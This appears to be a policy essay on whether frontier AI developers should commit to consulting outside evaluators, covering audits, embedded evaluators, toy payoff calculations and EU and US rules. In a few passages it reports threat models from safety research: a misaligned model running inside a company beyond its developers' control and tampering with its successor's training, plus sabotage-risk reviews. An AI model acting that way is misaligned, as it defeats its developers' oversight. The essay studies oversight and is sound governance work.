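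Internal agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) may also have access that a customer's version would lack, including to model weights, production code and the systems that run safety tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could start running inside the company beyond its developers' control, or tamper with the training of its successor. Those outcomes are predictions, but the Hugging Face incident did happen. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development.

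A promise about internal use is also the easiest to break, because a company can skip a review without hurting its reputation if nobody outside can tell. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators inside the company continuously. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after events such as a major increase in capability, a change in an agent's permissions or the failure of a safety control. Evaluators already inside the company would be more likely to notice such events than outsiders who wait for the company to report them.

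### What three proposals ask for

Three texts from 2026 set out what stronger outside scrutiny should involve, mainly continuing or repeated examination of a company. A duty to consult outsiders before a particular decision would have to fit within that examination.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, and that the public could not interpret them all anyway, but that sceptics are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". It proposes that independent auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, and check both its claims and its practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal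 for the most advanced developers, they spend months gathering evidence directly. The third level is the first at which they review major decisions, including training runs and deployments, as the company makes them. When the paper appeared in January, it called that level very difficult to achieve.

The paper supports wide adoption of auditing but formally recommends making it compulsory only for government purchasing. Public agencies would require audits before buying AI services, especially in health and defence. A developer that refused an audit could still release its model to everyone else.

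Charnock and colleagues, writing in September, focus on internal use, where practices change so quickly that findings soon go out of date. They want outside evaluators to work within the company and examine at least how it monitors its agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models remain aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. These embedded evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, including to non-public systems, and would publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

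The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, after several chief executives had endorsed embedded evaluation. The signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want to ensure that such evaluations are credible. They ask for independence, access, several evaluating organisations with differing views, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They want such conditions "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight.

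| Proposal | Advice | Publication | Escalation | Approval right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Auditors recommend remedies | Public summary, which the auditor confirms is fair | Full report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators | None proposed |
| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators make recommendations; the developer must answer them | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | To a senior employee, then the board or another oversight body; later also to government | None proposed |
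| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators share conclusions, including disagreements; no stated duty to answer | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process | Direct contact with boards and other oversight bodies | None proposed |

This agreement counts for less than three separate endorsements would, because Markus Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI and Stephen Casper of Harvard co-wrote both papers and signed the letter. Staff of METR and Transluce, which carry out such evaluations, also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the letter. Their experience is a good reason to listen to them, but their organisations would gain work and influence if developers adopted the proposals.

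### If the developer can ignore the advice

None of the proposals would require developers to get outsiders' approval, so critics may reasonably question whether a duty to consult would change much. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, shares this concern.

The earlier calculation, which assumed that the developer could repair any fault for free, helps show when this objection succeeds. Suppose instead that repairs cost money, and that a reviewer has just proved that the fault exists. The developer now knows that it will lose 20 if it launches the model unrepaired, whereas before it saw only a 5% chance of that loss. It will therefore pay for any repair that costs less than 20, even if nobody forces it to.

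The critics are right about repairs that cost between 20 and 200. Society would want such a repair, but the developer is better off ignoring advice to make it. A developer that expects this advice also has little reason to ask for it, so an optional review is easy to drop when the advice may be unwelcome.

Publication can narrow the gap. If customers and courts would punish a company more for ignoring a documented warning, its share of the harm might rise from 20 to 60, and it would then pay for repairs costing up to 60. Even a private report can have some of this effect, because a court may order the company to hand it over. Charnock and colleagues cite a US federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that developers may also invest in better safeguards earlier if they know a review is coming. Developers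 have also fixed faults that government testers found before release.

An approval right would reach the most expensive cases too. But it would also let a mistaken evaluator block a sound launch, and it would give a private organisation the final word on how much risk the public should accept in return for a model's benefits. Charnock and colleagues expect that developers may be less willing to take part voluntarily if evaluators can report serious concerns to a government, and an approval right would presumably deter more of them. For now, they propose taking ignored warnings to the board, which helps only if the board has the independence and power to overrule management.

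The objection therefore shows that a duty to consult is not enough for the most costly faults. But it gives no reason to prefer optional consultation, which lets the developer avoid hearing the advice as well as ignore it.

### Credit for decisions already made

Consultation could even make matters worse. A company could decide to launch a model, invite respected evaluators to look at it briefly, and then tell the public that independent experts had examined it. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing that a review took place could create "a false sense of security".

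In the invented example, suppose an empty review costs 0.5 and catches nothing, but outsiders still reward it with 1.5 in trust. The developer nets 1, twice what it gains from the proper review. As long as outsiders can't tell the two apart, a rational developer will choose the empty one. A binding commitment that required only "an external review" would still allow that.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators let it, in many cases, approve each member of the research teams and choose which employees they interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer. But its criticism draws on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators had published, and readers who know those terms can judge for themselves how much credit the review deserves. Apollo, for example,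 disclosed in its announcement that OpenAI could withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring every audit report to state its scope, exclusions and level of assurance. Financial auditors have long struggled with what the paper calls an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while the auditors have promised much less. Stating the level of assurance won't close that gap for everyone, but it would make it harder for a developer to present three weeks of tests as a verdict on the whole company.

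The timing of an outside review matters as much as its depth. Anthropic's formal review normally follows its executives' approval of a Risk Report, so a favourable review could lend credibility to a decision that the reviewers had no chance to influence. A duty to consult reviewers a stated interval before the decision would give them that chance. Evaluators can help by publishing the dates when they delivered their advice and when the company decided, so that readers can see which came first.

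## The case for keeping consultation optional

Developers seldom explain why they write that they "may" consult outsiders instead of promising that they will. Most of the stated reasons come from Anthropic and its staff. Observers have to infer the rest from the drawbacks such a promise would have for a developer.

The best evidence for discretion is that companies sometimes do more than they have promised. Anthropic must commission a formal outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if it heavily redacts a report on a "highly capable" model, a threshold that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as "a very high bar". Anthropic does not appear to have announced that any model has reached that threshold, yet METR reviewed several of its Risk Reports within a year. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's November agreements with its four evaluators, but still welcomes them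 because nobody was forcing the company to do anything. Supporters of discretion can argue that employees who care about safety bring about reviews like these, and that requiring them would add little except paperwork.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of its safety policy, made a similar argument in February 2026. He expected committed staff at some companies to do good work, and rivals then to feel pressure to match the parts the public can see. But he accepted that a company left free to do this work could also choose to do nothing. Optional wording works well for companies that would have consulted outsiders anyway, but nobody can tell from the wording which companies those are.

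### Decisions that can't wait

Suppose attackers have found a flaw in a model's safeguards and the developer has a corrected version ready. If the developer has promised to consult evaluators twenty working days before any release, it must leave the flaw open for about a month. No developer seems to have cited urgency as its reason for writing that it "may" consult outsiders, but observers can reasonably infer that reason, because companies have to make some decisions within hours.

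The invented figures from the case for binding commitments help show when delay matters. In that example, a review cost 2 and prevented expected harm of 10. The table adds a cost to society for each working day the release waits, and gives society's net benefit compared with releasing the model and never reviewing it. It assumes that a review takes twenty working days and catches every fault. In the middle row, a fault does its harm evenly over 200 working days, so a review that starts at release still prevents nine-tenths of it.

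| When the review happens | Delay costs nothing | Delay costs 0.1 a day | Delay costs 1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | +8 | +6 | −12 |
| After release, harm builds up slowly | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| After release, too late to prevent any harm | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A developer should release an urgent security fix first and consult afterwards. A later review achieves much less if the developer can't undo its decision, for example after publishing a model's weights. Urgency therefore justifies exempting some decisions from a duty to consult first, but not all. A company could also limit the duty to decisions that might raise the risk, leaving it free to restrict access or stop a training run without asking anyone.

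Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained an emergency clause. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post from October 2024, recounts that the company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only "in consultation with governmental authorities", and would present its case publicly as far as possible. Anthropic evidently thought it could consult somebody even in such an emergency. In October 2024 it replaced the clause with a footnote about competitors that lack equivalent safeguards. Under the footnote, if Anthropic lowered its own safeguards in response, it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate, but it no longer promised to consult officials first.

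A developer might call every close race with a rival an emergency. To prevent this, it could define an emergency as a situation in which waiting would seriously harm other people, so lost sales wouldn't count. It could also publish its reasons within days of using the exception.

### Leaks

Developers have raised concerns about confidentiality themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with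 earlier dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Withholding sensitive information can therefore also keep reviewers from learning about those risks.

Anthropic gave a few outsiders extensive access. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified, and that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.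 Newer partners have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The danger of leaks is a good reason to limit who sees the evidence and on whose computers. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises formal reviewers even sensitive passages, so a company with a lot to protect evidently considers the risk manageable, at least with reviewers it has chosen. This suggests that the danger of leaks doesn't prevent a developer from making consultation compulsory.

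Karnofsky raised the harder problem of a reviewer who sees confidential material and then criticises the company unfairly. The company can't easily defend itself without discussing that material in public, and it has already told everyone that the reviewer is credible. A second reviewer with the same access could help by disagreeing publicly. The company could avoid the problem by promising to seek advice in private, but would lose much of the trust that a published review can earn.

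### Too few reviewers

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that important decisions under Anthropic's new policy still depended on little more than the judgement of the chief executive and one other officer, and suggested strong third-party auditing. In the discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee replied in October 2024 that the company had committed to seeking expert feedback and was funding new evaluators, but that no third party seemed able to perform such an audit yet, so for the time being it felt like "a fabricated option".

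A member of METR disagreed, writing that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. This person acknowledged that METR was short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company. But some useful work would take much less labour than a full evaluation, such as commenting on a company's test plans or placing one METR employee inside it to observe.

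Events since then mostly support METR's diagnosis. In 2025 Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of a pilot risk report with METR, which then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published its assessment of the redactions (METR, 2026). METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR has presumably become more capable over the same period, but it could have done little of this work without the company's evidence.

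Independent evaluators are still scarce. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the work. The arrangement appears not to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of independence.

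Non-profits that might review Anthropic have their own ties to the company. Karnofsky noted that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community socially and could become major donors to these organisations. He also doubted that government agencies would want to comment publicly on individual companies. By October 2026, only METR had reached the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, and a month later it was also one of OpenAI's four evaluators.

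A developer can state in advance what happens if no suitable reviewer is available. The METR member suggested in 2024 that if METR had a formal arrangement with a company but lacked the staff for an evaluation, both would usually want to tell the public that the company had done its part. A binding commitment could include an exception for such cases if the reviewer confirmed that it was unavailable.

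Karnofsky also gave a reason to make the promise before there are enough reviewers. Anthropic's commitment to compulsory review at some later capability level pushes the company to gain experience now and shows potential reviewers that there will be demand for their work. That favours a binding promise with a delayed start over leaving review optional indefinitely.

### Rules that go out of date

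A developer may promise a particular test today and learn next year that it was the wrong one. Anthropic has given this reason, with examples. Its 2023 policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said the delay had allowed better tests. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones.

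Anthropic had also replaced placeholder tasks in its old policy with tasks it considered a stronger test. The old policy mentioned a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that its techniques couldn't predict a model's abilities confidently enough to establish one. It concluded that it needed more flexibility.

These are a company's judgements of its own lapses, but the Hugging Face incident supports the general point. If Apollo Research is right that the problem arose too early for tests of a finished model to catch, a developer could have kept a promise to have every finished model tested by outsiders and still missed the problem.

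A developer can, however, commit to asking for advice without specifying the test, and let the reviewer decide what to examine. It can also set criteria for choosing reviewers instead of naming an organisation that may close or lose its independence. One critic in the 2024 discussion had wanted Anthropic to commit to specific security measures, but changed his mind because nobody knew which measures would matter. He now preferred commitments about process, but added that strong ones require external auditing.

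I think he was right about the connection.

When a developer keeps its technical standards flexible, outsiders have fewer fixed rules to judge its conduct by, so they depend more on someone with inside access. For example, according to Anthropic's 2024 account, some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An experienced reviewer might have noticed this omission, which flexible wording would not have corrected.

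### Effort in the wrong place

Karnofsky mainly argued that a fixed requirement can make a company less safe by drawing effort away from more useful work. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and later spent about a year pressing Anthropic to loosen its own policy. He wants to reduce risk as much as possible for a given burden on the business. He argued that a burdensome requirement that achieves little occupies the people who do the most valuable safety work and tempts staff to follow its wording rather than its purpose. It may also turn colleagues against safety rules in general.

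He credited the old policy with one partial success. It required strong protection against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards and help with things like making biological weapons. Many busy teams had to cooperate on this, and he believes they would have achieved less without the policy. The results for security were mixed. Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights, and may have passed over many smaller, duller improvements as a result.

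The next level of safeguards caused the most trouble. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development or slowing it drastically. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have to stop, and he expected its rivals to carry on. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the threshold, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

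Karnofsky was defending a change he had promoted at Anthropic, his employer. Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise to pause, some of them when choosing careers. His description of the pressure is still credible, partly because it is unflattering to Anthropic.

But this pressure came from a promise to stop. A duty to consult takes staff time and perhaps some weeks, after which the developer can go ahead, so its assessors have much less reason to bias their findings. If they do feel pressure to reach a convenient conclusion, that is a good reason to have someone else check it. Karnofsky himself supported more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) loosened the requirements but also extended external review, which he listed among the changes that excited him. He explained that Anthropic had not made such review compulsory at a lower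 capability level because it was high-stakes and experimental.

Karnofsky's argument does count against some triggers for consultation. If a developer must consult outsiders only after declaring a model highly capable, its assessors have a reason, though a weaker one, to avoid the declaration. Reviews at fixed intervals would remove that reason, but they would sometimes waste effort on models unlikely to have a serious fault, which is what Karnofsky worries about.

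### Blame and legal risk

If a developer consults outside reviewers and its model then causes a disaster, the developer may blame the reviewers, and they may answer that they only gave advice. Some companies may therefore prefer that whoever makes the decision also takes the blame. Anthropic leaves the final decision on its Risk Reports to two executives, but it doesn't cite blurred responsibility as a reason to keep consultation optional.

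Optional consultation can blur responsibility too. METR ran informal pilot evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude, and had to explain afterwards that it had not audited either model. During the 2025 pilot review, Anthropic's report and METR's assessment both went through several revisions as the two exchanged evidence, so METR influenced the document it was judging. METR described this process in an appendix, so readers can take that influence into account. A binding commitment can state that the developer alone remains responsible for its decision. That would be harder to maintain if the outsider had to approve the decision, because it would then share in making it.

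A public promise can also create legal liability. If a company broke it, customers or investors who relied on it might sue, and a regulator might call it deceptive. Company lawyers have an obvious reason to prefer wording such as "We may consult experts where appropriate", which is almost impossible to breach. This legal motive is also an inference. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate documents, but it says it does so to keep its voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks.

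Cautious wording can be honest, especially when a company doesn't know what it will be able to do. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time it reached the third, and more cautious wording would have misled fewer people. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic added that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, but according to Obsolete it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised.

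A developer can be cautious without saying only that it "may" consult outsiders. If it expects to consult them before most releases, it can say so, list any exceptions it foresees, and report how often it does so. Legal risk is a sound reason to avoid a promise that the developer doesn't intend to keep, but if it does intend to keep the promise, some liability is useful because it makes the promise more credible.

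### When exceptions swallow the promise

A developer that took all these objections seriously might write: "We will consult a reviewer who meets our published criteria before each decision that could significantly raise the risk. If an emergency prevents this, or no qualified reviewer is available, we will publish the reason within five working days and complete the review as soon as possible." The developer could also restrict access to its most sensitive secrets and let the reviewer choose the tests.

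Together, such exceptions could make the commitment as weak as one to consult "where appropriate". A company could call one launch urgent, reject every available reviewer before the next, and withhold important evidence from a third review. But it would have to give a reason each time, and observers could count the exceptions. If it used one for nine releases out of ten, they would know that the promise meant little. Outsiders can't count decisions about internal use, so an embedded evaluator or the board would need to see a complete list of them.

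Karnofsky's doubt about making any commitment under so much uncertainty also applies to a promise to consult outsiders. He thinks good commitments are harder to write than he once believed, and his year-long effort at Anthropic suggests that bad ones can be slow to remove. A yearly expiry date would limit the damage, since the company would have to decide whether to renew the promise and could explain publicly what had gone wrong with it.

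A lasting shortage of reviewers who are both competent and independent would be harder to overcome. The developer would then have to use the exception every time and could keep its promise for years without consulting anyone.

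## The case for binding all developers together, by agreement or law

Some people want outside input to be compulsory for every frontier developer at once, through an agreement among the companies or a law. They think a promise that binds only one company mostly gives business to its rivals. A developer may therefore be willing to consult outsiders, and able to find good ones, yet refuse to commit to it while its rivals remain free not to.

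### Why two willing developers both decline

In the earlier invented figures, a developer that promised and held a review came out 0.5 ahead if outsiders believed it. Now suppose two such developers are about to launch similar models, and that if only one waits for a review, it loses sales worth 3 to the other. The developer that waits ends up with 0.5 minus 3, or −2.5, and its rival with 3.

| | B consults | B skips the review |
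|---|---|---|
| **A consults** | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets −2.5, B gets 3 |
| **A skips the review** | A gets 3, B gets −2.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A expects B to consult, A gets 0.5 by consulting too or 3 by skipping. If A expects B to skip, A loses 2.5 by consulting or breaks even by skipping. Either way, A does 2.5 better by skipping, and the same holds for B. Both therefore skip and get nothing, although each would get 0.5 if both consulted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Society loses the most, because each review would still be worth a net 8 to it, and the 3 in sales doesn't affect that total because it only moves from one company to the other.

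Even if developers promised each other not to skip review, each would still gain 2.5 by breaking that promise on launch day. A penalty above 2.5 would remove that incentive if inspectors caught every skipped review. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

The trap also disappears if a developer that consults alone loses less than 0.5 in sales. Suppose the loss of 3 builds up evenly over a wait of twenty working days, or 0.15 a day. A review that delays the launch by three days then costs 0.45, so a developer will consult regardless of what its rival does. If the reviewers work alongside the company's own testers, the review might not delay the launch at all.

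Developers also face the same choice again at the next launch. Suppose each consults for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other skips. Skipping then yields 3 once and nothing afterwards, while consulting yields 0.5 every time. Consulting is the better choice if each developer gives the next launch at least five-sixths of the weight it gives the present one. A company that expects a single breakthrough to decide the race will give the next launch much less weight than that. Each company must also be able to see whether the other consulted, and for internal use it usually can't.

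Exempting a rival weakens the rule. If a third developer is exempt and would take more than a sixth of the 3 in sales from each of the others, the two that have to consult are worse off than with no rule. They then have a reason to lobby against it, even if society would gain from the reviews.

### Anthropic's collective action argument

Anthropic used a similar argument to justify rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. The old policy committed the company to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused to build better safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that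 this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument depends on Anthropic's belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but the company has an obvious interest in believing it. Anthropic also combines the argument with a different one, that a company can't build some safeguards alone. Its February announcement cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. A promise from Google or OpenAI would not remove that obstacle.

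Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which ones must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments for safety are adequate. That is closer to an approval right than to a duty to consult. Until such a system exists, Anthropic suggests that standards bodies or auditors could review these arguments under voluntary arrangements.

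#### What Anthropic promises to do if its rivals do the same

Appendix A of the policy contains commitments that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. While it has such a lead, no rival is close enough to take its sales.

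Anthropic makes another commitment for when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall standard, again delaying if necessary. This resembles the strategy of consulting for as long as the other developer does, but a single careless rival would release Anthropic from the commitment because the condition must hold for all of them.

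Under the remaining commitment, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic "will make a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. A competitor that bound itself to consult outsiders might trigger this clause, if outside review counts as a way of reducing risk.

These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, where Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. The two-developer trap is strongest in this case, which is perhaps also the most likely one. The commitments are also hard to apply because, as Anthropic admits, it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

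An outside evaluator such as METR, which has worked inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, might be able to tell each company whether the other meets a standard without revealing any secrets. Both companies would have to agree to this in advance. Appendix A does not mention the possibility, and none of its commitments requires Anthropic to consult anybody.

#### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, accept that the collective action problem is real. They first reacted negatively to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, but viewed it more positively after studying it. They point out that the old policy was already conditional. Anthropic started from strong safeguards, but a footnote allowed it to relax them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The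 difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic then keeps the safeguards it started with.

Williams and Freund still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. They call such steps "relatively low-cost". They also argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should campaign harder for stronger rules if only collective action can solve the problem and current regulation is insufficient. They found that its efforts fell short of this. Their article dates from early 2026, so it doesn't cover what Anthropic did after the summer's incidents.

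### Does an argument about pausing apply to consulting?

A company that pauses for six months while its rivals carry on may lose its place at the frontier, whereas asking three experts to read a report takes some staff time. Anthropic's experience suggests that this difference matters. The company says it put its third level of safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but it worries about the levels above. When it dropped its promise to pause, it kept a duty to commission outside reviews in certain cases, regardless of what competitors do.

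But a review's findings can set a developer back more than the review itself. If reviewers find a serious fault that will take four months to repair, the developer faces the choice Anthropic describes, with a written warning on file, while a rival whose model has the same fault launches without knowing about it. If the reviewers publish their findings, the developer may also look more dangerous than a company that kept reviewers out. A developer that foresees this has a reason not to ask for a review, even an inexpensive one.

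A single developer can therefore reasonably bind itself to reviews that run alongside its own tests, and to publishing its replies to the advice. These commitments cover most of what a duty to consult requires. They are especially easy to make for internal use, where there are no launch-day customers to lose, though a delay may still slow the company's research. The collective action argument is much stronger when the commitment is a month-long wait before every release, or a duty to repair whatever the reviewers find. In those cases, a developer can reasonably ask that its rivals face the same rule.

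### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several large technology companies met President Trump and signed a document on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. All of these companies except Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to the others, compete directly to build the most capable models.

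The document, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is, in its own words, a joint commitment and a statement of principles. The companies promise to have "robust internal controls", and the provision on outsiders refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) adds that the text covers a board committee and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

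The Accord does address the fear of acting alone. An executive who wants outside auditors can now tell colleagues that the company's main American rivals have agreed to use them too. But the signatories didn't agree to a fine, so each still gains 2.5 from skipping a review, minus any damage to its reputation from breaking its promise. Hiring an auditor is also a weaker commitment than asking for advice before a particular decision, because a company could honour the clause by having its controls checked once a year by an auditor who never sees a model before its release. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed at Seoul, are not among the six signatories, and neither is any Chinese developer.

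Competition law may limit what a stronger agreement could contain. Rivals who jointly promise to hold back their products for a month risk looking like a cartel, though they could probably each promise to hire an auditor without that risk. A statute avoids this problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

### What the laws require

Legislators have so far been more willing to make developers describe their use of outsiders than to make them use any.

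#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a binding duty to consult. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks (severe, large-scale harms), in addition to their own tests. They must complete a full assessment of these risks before putting the model on the EU market.

The Code allows two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside tests for a given risk if its model is at least about as safe, with respect to that risk, as a comparison model that meets the Code's conditions. It may also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

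The exception for a failed search is a sensible response to the shortage of reviewers, because a company needs evidence that it looked and can't just claim that nobody suitable exists. The comparison with another model is easier to skew in the developer's favour, since the developer makes it.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined in July 2025. But the AI Act binds them all. A company that hasn't signed must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, which could exceed the sales it gained by launching a few weeks early. The requirements apply mainly to models on their way to the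 market, so they are a weaker check on models that a company keeps for internal use.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, defined partly by annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, though a developer could comply by reporting that none did.

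The penalty gives SB 53 more force than this suggests. According to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. The state can punish a developer for consulting only one outside evaluator before a release if it wrote in its framework that it "will" consult two, but not if it wrote that it "may" consult them.

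New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it too relies on published frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | Who must take part | Before which decision | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
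| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators | Putting a model on the EU market | A similarly safe or safer model; no evaluator found after an early search | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody, unless the developer's framework requires it | None set by the law | Whatever the framework allows | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody, unless the developer's framework requires it | None set by the law | Whatever the framework allows | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
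| White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator | None named in the auditor clause | Not needed, as the Accord is voluntary | None |

A fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. If a month's lead over a rival is worth $100 million in sales, a company that breaks the rules to get it still comes out $99 million ahead, even if it is sure to be fined. Such fines probably deter companies mostly through the publicity and lawsuits that may follow.

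#### Rewards and registers for auditors

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was to be voluntary, and developers of certified models would have received some protection against injury lawsuits. In the two-developer example, a reward worth more than 2.5 for holding a review has the same effect as a fine of that size for skipping it. But legal protection also reduces the developer's own share of the harm, which gives it less selfish reason to repair a fault.

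AB 1405 would have set up a state register of people who audit AI systems, with standards for their conduct and independence, but would not have required developers to hire an auditor. Such a register would make a later duty to consult easier to write, because legislators could refer to "an enrolled auditor" instead of defining independence themselves.

#### Congress

A California law can reach many of the leading American developers, because several have their headquarters in the state and the others want to do business there. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI endorsed several California bills, including AB 1864 on biological threats. Forkast reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described the strategy as "reverse federalism", in which California's rules become the national standard in practice. OpenAI has also called on Congress to pass mandatory rules. A company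 might do this because it is caught in the two-developer trap or because it expects to help write the rules.

State rules have an uncertain future because President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. By early October 2026, a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general had urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A federal duty would bind American rivals equally, but not a Chinese developer with no American business. By the earlier calculation, companies could fairly object if such developers stood to take more than about a sixth of the lost sales.

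### Do enforceable promises lead to weaker ones?

Under SB 53, each promise a company adds gives it another way to break the law. Suppose a developer sincerely intends to consult before each release, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miss a deadline by accident. If the fine is 10, the expected fine is 1, so a promise that was worth 0.5 to the developer now leaves it 0.5 worse off. Its lawyers will advise it to write that it "may" consult, which makes the commitment optional.

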